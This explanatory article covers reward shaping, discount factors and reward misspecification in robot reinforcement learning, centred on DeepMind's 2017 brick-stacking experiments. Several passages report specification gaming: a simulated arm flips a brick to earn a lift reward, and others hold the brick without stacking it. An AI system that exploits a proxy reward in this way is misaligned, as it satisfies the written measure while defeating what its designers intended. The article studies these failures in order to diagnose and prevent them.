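# Long-term rewards and reward shaping in robot learning, and how they can distort the intended behaviour

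## How a robot learns a task from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result with a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. Roboticists use it to teach robots to run, grasp and stack, mostly in simulation, where an arm can fail millions of times without breaking anything. Success at a whole task is often too rare to learn from, so they usually add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Shaping can make it possible to learn a task that the robot otherwise couldn't, but it can also teach the robot a different task from the one its designer intended.

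### One arm and two blocks

Suppose a red block and a green block are on a table, and a designer wants a robot arm to pick up the green block and put it on the red one.

The *state* is the positions and speeds of the arm's joints, its fingers and the blocks at a given moment. An *action* is one command to the arm. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm that receives fifty commands a second. Each command consists of four numbers, three for where the gripper should go and one for how far apart its fingers should be. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. A three-second episode with this arm has 150 steps, one for each command.

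After every step the reward function, a piece of code that the designer supplies, computes the reward. The simplest version for this task gives 1 on the step when the green block comes to rest on the red one, and 0 on every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The blocks start in different places each time, so training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over many episodes. The designer's wishes affect training only as far as this sum reflects them.

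Suppose the arm completes the stack at step 150 and receives its reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, that reward adds 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.22, to the return from the start of the episode. With γ = 0.98, the value Nair and colleagues chose, it adds about 0.05. With γ = 0.9, it adds roughly a ten-millionth, which is effectively zero.

The discount depends on how many steps away a reward is, not how many seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) stretched standard simulated manipulation tasks to ten times their usual number of steps, partly to imitate robots that take commands at a higher rate. A reward that was 50 steps away is then 500 steps away. At γ = 0.99, its weight drops from about 0.61 to less than 0.01, even if the arm makes the same movement in the same time.

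### Why success alone is a poor teacher

An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. The learning algorithm improves the policy by comparing returns across episodes, making the actions that preceded higher returns more likely and the others less likely. If every episode returns 0, the algorithm has no basis for favouring some actions over others.

Jin, Kaliff and colleagues (2025), in *Can Visuo-motor Policies Benefit from Random Exploration Data?*, measured how often real robot arms at KTH in Stockholm would stack one cube on another by chance. They considered a full stack from purely random commands so unlikely that they split the task in two and simplified it. For the grasp, a fixed routine raised the gripper, moved it to a random spot, lowered it and closed it, so only the spot was left to chance. About 5% of these attempts caught the cube. For the stack, the robot started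 with one cube already in the gripper and the other always at the centre of the workspace, and random drop-off positions produced a stack about 2% of the time. If the two chances are independent, about one attempt in a thousand would do both, even with the routine's help and in a workspace 15 centimetres square.

Without such help, a robot is much less likely to find a reward. In *Quality Diversity under Sparse Reward and Sparse Interaction* (2023), random search succeeded about 0.06% of the time at best in simulated tasks that ended with the grasp. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues let a simulated arm move all nine of its joints and rewarded it only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. According to Nair and colleagues, the difficulty of finding any reward grows exponentially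 with the number of steps and the number of dimensions of movement.

A success-only reward can still describe the task well. Ecoffet and colleagues solved the shelf problem with that same reward. Their method stored promising states, returned the simulator to them and explored from there, and the policies they trained on the resulting trajectories put the object on the shelf in 99% of trials. Nobody can reset a real table to a saved state in this way. Nair and colleagues also kept a success-only reward, and used 100 human demonstrations to bring the arm to the block. Their comparison method, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at reaching wherever the block ended up. It never learned to lift a block to a target in the air, because random movement almost never grasped one. The robot needs guidance towards its first success, and changing the reward is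 the most common way to provide it, but not the only one.

### Sparse, dense and shaping rewards

A *sparse reward* changes only when the task, or a marked part of it, is done. In a typical pick-and-place example from *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), the reward is 1 if the arm has placed the block within 0.05 units of the target and 0 otherwise. Nair and colleagues used a reward of −1 at every step until the block is within 5 centimetres of its goal, and 0 from then on. This reward is non-zero at nearly every step but still sparse, because it is the same whether the gripper is closing on the block or moving at the other end of the table.

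Sparse rewards can also mark stages of a task. For stacks of two to four blocks, *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) compares a binary reward, which is −1 until every block is in place, with an incremental one, which is the number of blocks in place minus the total number. With two blocks, the incremental reward starts at −2, rises to −1 when one block is in place, and reaches 0 when both are. The arm therefore gets feedback partway through the task, but still gets none while approaching the first block.

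A *dense reward* gives information at nearly every step. The obvious choice is to increase the reward as the green block gets closer to its place on top of the red one. But this term stays constant while the gripper approaches, because the block does not move until it is grasped, so designers tend to add another term for the distance between gripper and block. Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, used both distances to train an arm to stack three cubes. Their reward had seven terms in total, which is not unusual for such a small task. The other five were a bonus weighted at 150 for reaching the goal, a one-time bonus with the same weight for each sub-goal, and penalties for wasteful movement, for touching the table and for tilting the gripper.

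The *task reward* is the part that defines success. A *shaping reward* is whatever the designer adds to it to guide learning. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, write the relation as a plain sum:

total reward = task reward + shaping reward

"Dense" describes how often a reward carries information, and "shaping" describes why a term was included. The two overlap, and people often use the words interchangeably, but a reward can be one without the other. A single bonus for the first grasp is a sparse shaping reward. Jeon and colleagues' running humanoid has a dense task reward, because its task is to match the commanded speed at each step.

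Training maximises the total reward without distinguishing the part that defines success from the part added only to help the robot learn. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat the shaped problem as a new problem. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), drawing on their work on brick stacking in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, warn that shaping typically alters the solution. In theory, one type of shaping, called potential-based shaping, does not change which policies are best.

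### Intended task, written reward, learned policy

When the arm fails to stack the block, the reward function may not match what the designer wants, or the trained policy may not have learned to earn a high reward. Finding the fault requires distinguishing the designer's goal, what the reward function computes and what the policy does.

A robot might be meant to stand a green block on a red one, but be rewarded whenever the green block is within 5 centimetres of a point above the red one. An arm that holds the block there and never lets go would earn this reward without completing the task. The block-stacking reward in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* addresses this by adding 1 for moving the gripper away once all the blocks are in place. A mismatch between the written reward and the intended task is called *reward misspecification*. *Consequentialist Objectives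 and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the function r\* for the designer's actual preferences and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises instead. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) argues that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, not as its definition.

A *training failure* is a different fault, in which the policy has not learned to maximise even the reward as written. Anca and colleagues' reward seems to favour the intended behaviour, since finishing the tower earned the large bonus and ended the episode, which stopped the distance penalties. Yet with all the reward terms active from the start, the arm stacked three cubes in 0% of attempts after 30 billion steps and 45 hours of computing. They then kept the same goal but rewarded one cube at first, later two, and later three, and shuffled the stacking order between episodes. The success rate reached 90% after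 21.5 billion steps.

A training failure and a misspecified reward look alike to an onlooker, because in both cases there is no tower. Longer training may fix a training failure, but with a misspecified reward it may well make the behaviour worse as the robot gets better at earning that reward. The experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) separate the two by training each agent on the written reward and then scoring it on the true one. For the arm, that means logging the return and counting the towers separately. A high return with no towers suggests that the reward is wrong, while a low return with no towers suggests a training failure, although the reward may also be misspecified in a way that goes unnoticed until the policy is good enough to exploit it.

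Shaping can also cause failures that come partly from the reward and partly from training. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a household robot that earns reward for reducing its straight-line distance to a coffee machine and ends up in a dead end. Reaching the machine may still earn the most under the written reward, so the robot has failed in training, but the added reward led it into the dead end. Anca and colleagues raise the same concern about shaping terms that accidentally create a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a much better one exists.

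Some papers define specification or misspecification more broadly. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) includes the training environment and the learning algorithm in the specification, as well as the reward. In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), a reward is misspecified when the policy the agent finds for it does not meet the user's expectations. This definition usefully covers users who are mistaken about what their reward will lead to, but because it judges the reward by the policy, a sound reward with a poor learning algorithm could also count as misspecified. The narrower usage is more helpful for someone repairing a robot.

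An added reward may help the robot learn the task or change which task it learns.

### What "long-term reward" can mean

An *immediate reward* is the reward for a single step, regardless of what happens afterwards. "Long-term reward" has no standard definition in robotics. Broadly, it means anything that makes an action's value depend on later outcomes, and three quite different mechanisms fit that description.

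A robot can receive a single reward for finishing a task, such as 1 for a completed stack, or a reward for each stage, such as some for the grasp and more for the stack. Recent work on long tasks tends to favour stage rewards. The experiments in *GORDON* (2026), which learns rewards from demonstrations, suggest that a single reward for the full task is enough to guide training on short tasks, but that long tasks generally need a reward that also reflects their stages. Some of the comparison methods in those experiments learned to open a drawer or a box and got no further. *RoboLongR* (2026) replaces separate rewards with a continuous progress score between 0 and 1, computed from everything the camera has seen so far. The score is meant to count progress only when the earlier steps it depends on have happened.

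The remaining mechanism is a discount factor near 1, which gives distant rewards more weight without adding new ones. Jeon and colleagues note that sparse task rewards typically require it. However, it makes credit assignment harder, because the robot must work out which of the 150 commands before a successful stack contributed to it.

A designer who decides that the arm needs more long-term reward might raise the reward for the finished stack from 1 to 10, add a reward for the grasp, or raise γ from 0.98 to 0.99. Unlike the other two changes, rewarding the grasp gives the arm something to learn from before its first stack and lets it earn reward without ever building one.

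## An experiment in stacking two bricks

In 2017 Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. They tried four versions of the reward and described some of the ways their rewards produced the wrong behaviour. Their learning algorithm is old now, but the task is small enough that a reader can trace each failure to a particular part of the reward.

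### The arm and the bricks

The arm had nine degrees of freedom, meaning nine joints that moved independently, six in the arm and three in the fingers. At every step, the policy set the speed of all nine joints. An episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. It began with the arm in a random position and, for the full task, both bricks on the table.

The simulator gave the policy the angle and speed of each joint, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet, so the policy did not have to interpret camera images. Without the distances to the bricks, training took two to three times as many steps.

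Popov and colleagues used a variant of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose actions and another to predict the return from those actions. For each condition they trained ten agents, which were copies of the policy with different random initial weights. After every 30 training episodes, they ran each agent through ten test episodes.

They also trained the two halves of the task separately. In one half the arm had to lift a brick from the table, and in the other it started with the brick in its gripper and had to stack it. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise was enough for both. The first successful policies appeared after about 300,000 steps for lifting and 200,000 for stacking. The algorithm could therefore learn each half without shaping, but it had trouble when one policy had to do both in a single episode.

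### Four versions of the reward

For the full task, Popov and colleagues compared the success reward with three shaped versions. The table gives the reward for a single step in each situation.

| Situation at this step | Success reward only | Grasp reward added | Reach reward also added | Full composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers away from the first brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.125, rising as the fingers approach |
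| Fingers around the first brick | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| First brick more than 3 cm above the table | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the brick nears its place |
| First brick stacked on the second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At each step, the arm receives only the reward for its current stage, so an arm that has lifted the brick gets 0.25, not 0.25 plus the 0.125 for reaching. It receives that reward again on every step it stays in that stage. If it completes the stack with 100 steps left, it collects 1 on each of them, and Popov and colleagues took an average return above 100 as a sign that a policy reliably completes the whole task. An arm that lifts the brick and just holds it also keeps collecting reward, so whether stacking earns more depends on the reward amounts, the time left and the discount factor.

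The smooth terms in the last column use the function 1 − tanh²(wd), where d is a distance and w a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls off. The function equals 1 when the distance is zero and approaches 0 as the distance grows. For a brick in the air, the reward is

0.25 + 0.25 × (1 − tanh²(wd))

with d measured from the brick to its place on top of the other one.

With the success reward alone, the agents made no progress, because the arm almost never stacked the bricks by accident. Adding the grasp reward taught them to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reach reward made them learn to grasp much sooner, but they still did not learn to stack. Only the full composite reward produced policies that completed the whole task. Training took fewer than 10 million steps, which 16 robots working in parallel could collect in under 10 hours.

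The table suggests why the third version got stuck. Once the arm has lifted the brick, it receives 0.25 whether it holds the brick just above its target or far away. Nothing in the reward guides it from the grasp to the stack, so it faces the original exploration problem again from a later starting point. The full version steadily raises the reward as the arm brings the brick closer to the second one. But it also adds a smooth term for approaching the first brick, and Popov and colleagues did not test the two terms separately. The term for the second brick more likely caused the improvement, since the agents could already grasp without the other one.

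### Three failures

While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected failures. They briefly describe three and show examples in a video, but they do not report how often each one occurred or exactly which reward amounts were in use. The cases are therefore good evidence that a sensible-looking reward can go wrong in these ways, but they do not show how likely that is.

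In one case the arm learned a grasp that was useless for stacking. It received rewards for having its fingers around the brick and then for having the brick in the air, and a clumsy grip meets both conditions as well as a careful one. The designers wanted a grip that would let the arm set the brick down squarely on the other. A bad grip does reduce the total reward the arm can earn, because it puts the stacking reward out of reach. But an arm that has never completed a stack has no experience of that reward, and the bad grip is well established by the time it might gain any.

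In another case the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it. It received the grasp reward for holding the brick up, while the designers wanted it to put the brick down in the right place. The grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began, so to stack the brick the arm first had to accept less reward than it would have received by keeping still. The published reward values avoid this dip if the brick counts as lifted until it counts as stacked. The reward in the last column of the table then never falls from one row to the next.

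In the best-known failure, the arm turned the brick over on the table instead of lifting it, and still collected the reward for a grasp. The designers used the brick's height as the sign that the arm had lifted it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the height was measured at the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. They suggest that a fuller description of the goal would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

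*Specification gaming* gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of the brick's bottom face. A reader asked why, in that case, the arm did not put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face further. Krakovna replied that the arm had received a fixed reward once the bottom face was more than 3 cm up. Flipping the brick on the table was the easier way to get it.

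Krakovna and colleagues attribute behaviour of this kind to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The reward was certainly wrong, since it rewarded a lift that had not happened. But if the published amounts applied, a stacked brick earned four times as much reward per step as a flipped one, so a policy that stacked the bricks early in the episode would have earned more than one that only flipped the brick. In that case the flip was a local optimum, like the dead end on the way to the coffee machine, and the failure came partly from the reward and partly from training.

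### Starting partway through the task

Popov and colleagues also tried keeping the reward the same and changing where the episodes began. An arm that starts close to success is more likely to succeed by chance.

They first chose the starting positions by hand. Some episodes began as usual, with both bricks on the table, and others began with one brick already in the gripper. This improved the results for all three shaped rewards, and some agents now learned the whole task even with only the grasp reward added. With the success reward alone, the arm still made no progress, although it had learned to stack a brick it was already holding when trained only on that. The two starting points were probably too far apart. From the table, the arm still had to discover how to grasp and lift a brick with no reward along the way.

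They then spread the starting points along the whole route. A controller they had already trained ran the arm for a random number of steps, from one to the number it usually needed to finish the task, and the learning agent took over from there. These training episodes lasted only 50 steps, though the tests still ran for 150 steps from the ordinary start. The success reward was now enough for all ten agents to learn the full task within about 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots, roughly a tenth of what the full composite reward had required.

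Because grasping earned no reward, the arm gained nothing by holding the brick indefinitely or flipping it over. However, the method needs a controller or person that can already do at least part of the task. Popov and colleagues used a trained controller and suggest that a human demonstrator could do the same job. The million steps do not include training that controller. The demonstrator physically moves the arm and the bricks to the starting point, so the method does not require restoring a saved state and could work with a real arm and bricks.

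Nair and colleagues tested a version that does require a simulator. They started the episode at a random moment from one of their human demonstrations. With a reward only for the complete tower, this raised success at stacking four blocks from 1% to 54% but lowered it at three blocks from 99% to 89%. With a reward for each block in place, success at six blocks rose from 4% to 32%. These results come from very few training runs, with only one per method for six blocks.

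In their explanation, such restarts do harm by giving the agent too much practice at the later stages and inflating its predictions of the return. They help by exposing the agent to rewards that it would otherwise avoid trying for. Without them, agents that earned a reward for each block tended to stop partway up the tower, because adding another block might knock down the ones already in place.

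More recent work has removed the need for a demonstrator. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) generates starting states automatically in simulation. In some, the object is on the table and the gripper is at a random spot; in others, the gripper is next to the object, holding it in mid-air, or touching it close to its goal. Training draws from all of these at random, but the agents still learned the tasks backwards, succeeding first from states near the goal and later from everywhere else. On the harder versions of six tasks, including stacking one cube on another in a given orientation, this approach outperformed three methods that learned from 100 demonstrations.

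Yin and colleagues still use shaping. Besides rewarding success, they reward the arm for bringing the gripper near the object and the object near its goal, much as the full composite reward did in 2017. They use the same terms and weights for every task and find that the exact weights make little difference. This spares the designer most of the work of designing a reward for each new task, but their results don't show whether varied starting states and a success reward would be enough by themselves.

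### From simulation to real arms

Popov and colleagues tested their trained policies from 1,000 random starting positions for each task. The policies succeeded 99.2% of the time at lifting a brick, 98.2% at stacking one that was already in the gripper, and 95.5% at the full task. They do not say which combination of reward and starting states produced the full-task policy, so its success rate shows that the task was learnable but can't be used to rank the methods.

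All of this took place in simulation. Popov and colleagues report that early trials on a physical arm agreed well with the simulator, but they give no figures from those trials. They also note that a real robot would need extra equipment to locate the bricks, both for the policy and for the reward. If a camera-based estimate of a brick's height were off by a centimetre, it could lead to a reward for a grasp that never happened. This error could not arise in the simulator, where the exact position of every object is available.

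A year later, several of the same researchers moved on to a real arm. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) returned to a success-only reward for stacking, which the arm earned when the upper block touched neither the robot nor the ground. To help the arm earn this reward, the researchers added simple side tasks, such as touching or moving a block. Each side task had its own reward and policy, and a scheduler switched between the policies during an episode so that one might leave the arm in a useful position for the next. All the policies learned from the shared experience, but the side rewards did not count towards the return for stacking, so the arm could not improve its stacking score by holding on to the block.

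In simulation this method learned to stack reliably, while plain DDPG with the same success reward learned nothing. The method needed a lot of training, about 5,000 episodes for each of 36 simulated arms running in parallel. For the physical arm, Riedmiller and colleagues cut the controls from nine joint speeds to four simpler commands, and trained the arm only to lift a block and to bring one to a given place. It learned to lift after about 10 hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 test trials. They did not attempt stacking on the real arm.

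Yin and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then transferred them to a real arm that worked from camera images. The arm succeeded in 85% of attempts at inserting a peg, 56% at screwing in a table leg and 15% at fitting a drawer, whereas a policy that imitated 100 real demonstrations succeeded in about 2% on each task. In simulation, with exact positions instead of images, the original policies had succeeded in about 90% to 95% of attempts on the same three tasks. Their real-robot results do not include cube stacking.

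## What a long-term reward adds to immediate rewards

If only immediate reward counts, it made sense for the arm to lift a brick and then hold it. A learning algorithm can favour moving the brick towards the other one only if the reward for the finished stack also counts towards the actions that led to it. Designers can arrange this in several ways, but each makes learning harder in some respect.

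### A discount factor near 1

Suppose holding a brick pays 0.25 per step for ever. Stacking it takes 15 steps that pay nothing, and after that the stack pays 1 per step for ever. This is harsher than the reward amounts that Popov and colleagues published, which seem to keep paying the arm on its way to the stack. The returns are:

holding: 0.25 / (1 − γ)

stacking: γ¹⁵ / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Return from holding | Return from stacking |
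|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| 0.98 | 12.5 | 36.9 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 86 |

The rewards are the same in every row, but at γ = 0.9 the best policy never stacks the brick, so more training would only make the arm hold it more reliably.

Both returns are divided by 1 − γ, so that term cancels in the comparison. With k unpaid steps, stacking is better when

γᵏ > 0.25

where 0.25 is the reward for holding divided by the reward for a finished stack. At γ = 0.9, the arm can afford up to 13 unpaid steps. At 0.98 it can afford 68, and at 0.99 it can afford 137.

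Stacking is less worthwhile when episodes end and attempts can fail. With N steps left and no discounting, stacking yields a total reward of N − 15 and holding yields N/4, so stacking is better only if more than 20 steps remain. With discounting, if an attempt succeeds with probability p and a dropped brick yields no further reward, stacking is better only if pγᵏ > 0.25. At γ = 0.99, the arm would have to succeed in more than about 29% of its attempts, and early in training it succeeds far less often. This may partly explain why Nair and colleagues' agents tended to stop partway up a tower.

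A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards still count for much, at 1/(1 − γ) steps. The horizon isn't a sharp cut-off, because a reward at that distance keeps roughly 37% of its weight. Multiplying the horizon by the length of a step converts it to seconds. For a robot that takes 50 commands a second, *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) gives a horizon of about 0.1 seconds at γ = 0.8 and about 1 second at γ = 0.98. Nair and colleagues' arm also took 50 commands a second and used γ = 0.98, so its effective horizon was one second of a three-second episode.

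A longer horizon lets a robot account for later rewards but makes credit assignment harder, a trade-off that *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) also describes. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) measured both effects in simulated navigation. In one task, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each of 15 zones it visits, but each zone has its own deadline, and the episode ends if the robot misses one. Episodes can last 2,000 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004.

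In *Exploring Long-Horizon Reasoning with Deep RL in Combinatorially Hard Tasks*, a poster on the same work by Li, Vaezipoor and colleagues, the agent trained at γ = 0.99 went after easy rewards and soon let a zone expire. An agent trained without discounting went straight to the two zones that were about to expire.

That second agent needed a modified learning algorithm. When Li and colleagues set γ to 1 in standard PPO, final performance was worse on all three of their tasks, even though they scored the policies on undiscounted return. They attribute this to noise in the returns. When they ran the same policy 20 times from the same starting state, the variance of the undiscounted return rose steeply with episode length. The effect of one early action is hard to detect in a total that also includes everything that happened by chance over the next 2,000 steps. Their modified PPO predicts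 the variance of the return as well as its average, and updates more cautiously where the variance is high. Without discounting, it did at least as well as discounted PPO, though it generally needed more experience.

A lower discount factor can lead to a better policy even when the designer cares about the distant future. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise in limited data. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1 in a simulated foraging task. The best value rose from 0.938 to 0.969 as rewards became sparser, but stayed below 1.

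### A reward for finishing

The simplest long-term reward is given once, when the robot succeeds. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses this reward for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Each attempt ends either when the robot succeeds, with a reward of 1, or when it reaches a time limit, with a reward of 0.

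The final result then counts towards the value of every action in the attempt, so a clumsy grip that can't lead to a stack gets no reward. If γ is below 1, the reward also favours speed. At γ = 0.99, a stack after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and one after 30 steps is worth 0.74. Without discounting, both are worth the same.

Ending the episode also affects what the arm learns, because it cuts off all later rewards. If the arm gets a positive reward at every step until it finishes, a completion bonus may be too small to make up for the rewards it loses by finishing. If every step carries a penalty, reaching the end is valuable even without a bonus.

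The drawback, as in the brick experiment, is that an arm that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

### A cost for every step until success

In a minimum-time task, the robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. The undiscounted return is minus the number of steps taken, so a wasted step at the start lowers the return by as much as one just before the goal.

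With discounting, an attempt that takes T steps returns

−(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) = γᵀ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ)

The last term is the same for every attempt, so attempts differ only in γᵀ. A discounted step penalty therefore ranks policies in the same order as a single discounted reward at the goal.

In 2024, most designers thought minimum-time tasks were too hard to learn and preferred dense rewards. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared minimum-time tasks with dense rewards on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that must bring its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. The target was large in the easy version and small in the hard one. They trained 30 policies on each of three rewards, with the same algorithm and settings, then ran 5,000-step tests to measure how quickly the trained policies reached the target and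 how long they stayed there.

| Reward during training | Steps to reach the target (easy / hard) | Steps spent on the target (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance to the target; 1 inside it | 56.9 / 70.2 | 4,174 / 4,007 |
| 1 inside the target; 0 outside it | 49.6 / 72.4 | 4,033 / 3,825 |
| −1 per step until the fingertip stops on the target | 18.5 / 43.0 | 4,492 / 4,289 |

The distance reward produced the fastest learning and the step cost the slowest, but the step cost led to the best final policies. On the hard version, these policies scored higher on the distance reward than the policies trained on it. Arriving sooner also increases the distance reward, so the slower policies had not maximised the reward they were trained on, and their slowness was at least partly a training failure.

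The three versions differed in more than the reward. Only the minimum-time version required the fingertip to come almost to rest, and only its episodes ended when the arm reached the goal. Either difference could explain part of the gap in results, especially in how long the arm stayed on the target.

Vasan and colleagues also tried to predict whether a minimum-time task could be learned. They counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal by chance in 20,000 steps, and found that training went better when this count was higher. The count depended heavily on the time limit, after which the robot started again from a new position. In a simulated ball-in-cup task, the untrained policy reached the goal about 47 times with a limit of 10 steps, but less than once on average with a limit of 5,000.

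Changing the time limit did not change the task, because a timeout did not end the episode for the purpose of calculating the return. Step penalties kept adding up across restarts, and each restart added a further penalty. An arm that timed out three times at 100 steps, lost 20 for each restart and then reached the goal in 25 steps had a return of −385.

The researchers judged ten chance successes in 20,000 steps to be enough. With their settings, about one training update in eight would then include a moment when the robot reached the goal. They chose time limits to meet this threshold on four real robots and trained each from scratch on camera images. One arm had to move its fingertip to a red shape on a screen, and another had to bring its wrist camera close to a bean bag. Two wheeled robots had to approach a sticky note and a charger. All four learned their tasks, three after a little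 over an hour of movement and the fourth after about 4.4 hours, not counting resets and battery charging. On the two arms, minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than policies trained on a dense reward, a much smaller advantage than in simulation.

None of these robots had to grasp anything. In a stacking task with 150-step episodes, ten successes in 20,000 steps would mean stacking by chance in about one episode out of 13. Jin and colleagues' measurements on real arms imply a rate of about one episode in a thousand, even with a fixed routine doing most of the grasping. The threshold depends on the algorithm and its settings, but stacking from scratch falls far below it.

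More recent work has kept the step cost but no longer starts from random movement. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes with two real robot arms. The model first learned from demonstrations, and human operators corrected some of its later attempts. The reward is −1 per step, 0 at success and a large penalty for failure, with no discounting. Without the penalty, dropping the coffee after ten seconds would get a higher return than serving it after two minutes.

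A separate network, called a value function, passes information about the outcome back to earlier actions by estimating how many steps remain before success. Suppose it estimates 100 steps, and ten steps later it estimates 85. The arm got 15 steps closer in ten steps, so those actions receive a score of +5. If the arm fumbles and the estimate rises to 110, they receive −20. The policy learns which actions scored above or below a threshold, even if they came minutes before the end of the task. *ViVa* (2026) trains a similar network to predict the share of the episode that remains, plus 1 if the episode ended in failure, so a failed attempt always has a higher target value than a successful one at the same stage.

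Amin and colleagues report that their full method more than doubled successful completions per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The method also included the human corrections, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward alone. The results still show that a penalty for each step can work on long, real tasks if the robot already succeeds some of the time.

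### Rewarding closeness or arrival

The Reacher results raise the question of why a reward for being close and a reward for arriving should lead to different behaviour. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, approach it through control theory, where designers traditionally minimise the squared distance from a goal. If xₜ is the distance from the goal at step t, the two objectives to maximise are:

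classic control: exp(−½ Σ γᵗxₜ²)

goal-reaching: Σ γᵗ exp(−½xₜ²)

In the goal-reaching objective, a step at the goal adds 1 before discounting, and a step far from it adds almost nothing. A robot that starts far away and arrives after T steps scores about γᵀ/(1 − γ), the same expression as the return from stacking a brick. The classic objective adds up all the squared distances first, so a few steps very far from the goal can outweigh all the later ones.

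For example, an arm might be stuck behind an obstacle, 2 units from its goal. It can stay there, or take a detour that keeps it 6 units away for ten steps and then puts it at the goal for good. With γ = 0.95, the discounted sum of half the squared distances is 40 for staying and about 144 for the detour. Classic control minimises this sum, so it favours staying stuck. The goal-reaching objective is maximised, and it favours the detour, which scores 12 against 2.7 for staying.

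Lawrence and Mesbah prove that the classic objective, once rescaled, is a lower bound on the goal-reaching one. For a single attempt, and leaving out the cost of effort that control engineers usually include, the bound is

−(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ½xₜ² ≤ log[(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ exp(−½xₜ²)]

The score on the right is always at least as good as the score on the left, so a bad score on the left doesn't imply a bad score on the right. Both sides equal −2 for the arm that stays put, but for the detour the left side is −7.2 and the right side is −0.5. The two sides are equal only if the distance never changes, so Lawrence and Mesbah treat the objectives as equivalent only near the goal.

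The bound shows that the objectives can rank policies differently, but not that a dense reward will fail on any particular task. Where no detour is needed, the two rankings may well agree. Like other sparse rewards, the goal-reaching objective provides almost no guidance until the robot can look far enough ahead to reach the goal.

Lawrence and Mesbah tested the idea on a simulated double pendulum and a simulated chemical reactor. They trained pendulum controllers with two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. Only controllers trained on the goal-reaching objective with the more advanced optimiser kept the pendulum upright consistently. With the standard optimiser, controllers failed under both objectives.

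### Stages that depend on earlier stages

A reward function normally depends only on the current state and action, which is not enough when the order of events matters. For example, a robot arm may have to scan a block's label before stacking it. Once the block is on the tower, the scene looks the same whether or not the arm scanned the label. A reward computed from that scene is therefore the same too, and because skipping the scan saves time, the arm gets a higher discounted return by skipping it.

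A *reward machine* is a small automaton that keeps the missing record. Its three internal states here are "not scanned", "scanned" and "stacked". A signal from the scanner moves it from the first state to the second, and a completed stack moves it from the second to the third. Each change of state can carry a reward. The policy also receives the internal state as an input, so it can act differently before and after the scan. The arm now gets an early reward for the scan and can earn the stacking reward only if the scan came first.

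Someone has to define a reward machine's states and the events that connect them, and build detectors for those events. According to *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), writing a reward machine by hand is laborious, and mistakes in it can lead to unintended robot behaviour. If the scanner signal also fires when the arm passes by, the arm can collect the reward without scanning anything. Its method infers the machine from recorded behaviour, while *ARM-FM* (2025) automates the work with foundation models (large pretrained networks). Learned progress models can also track earlier stages without an explicit list of them.

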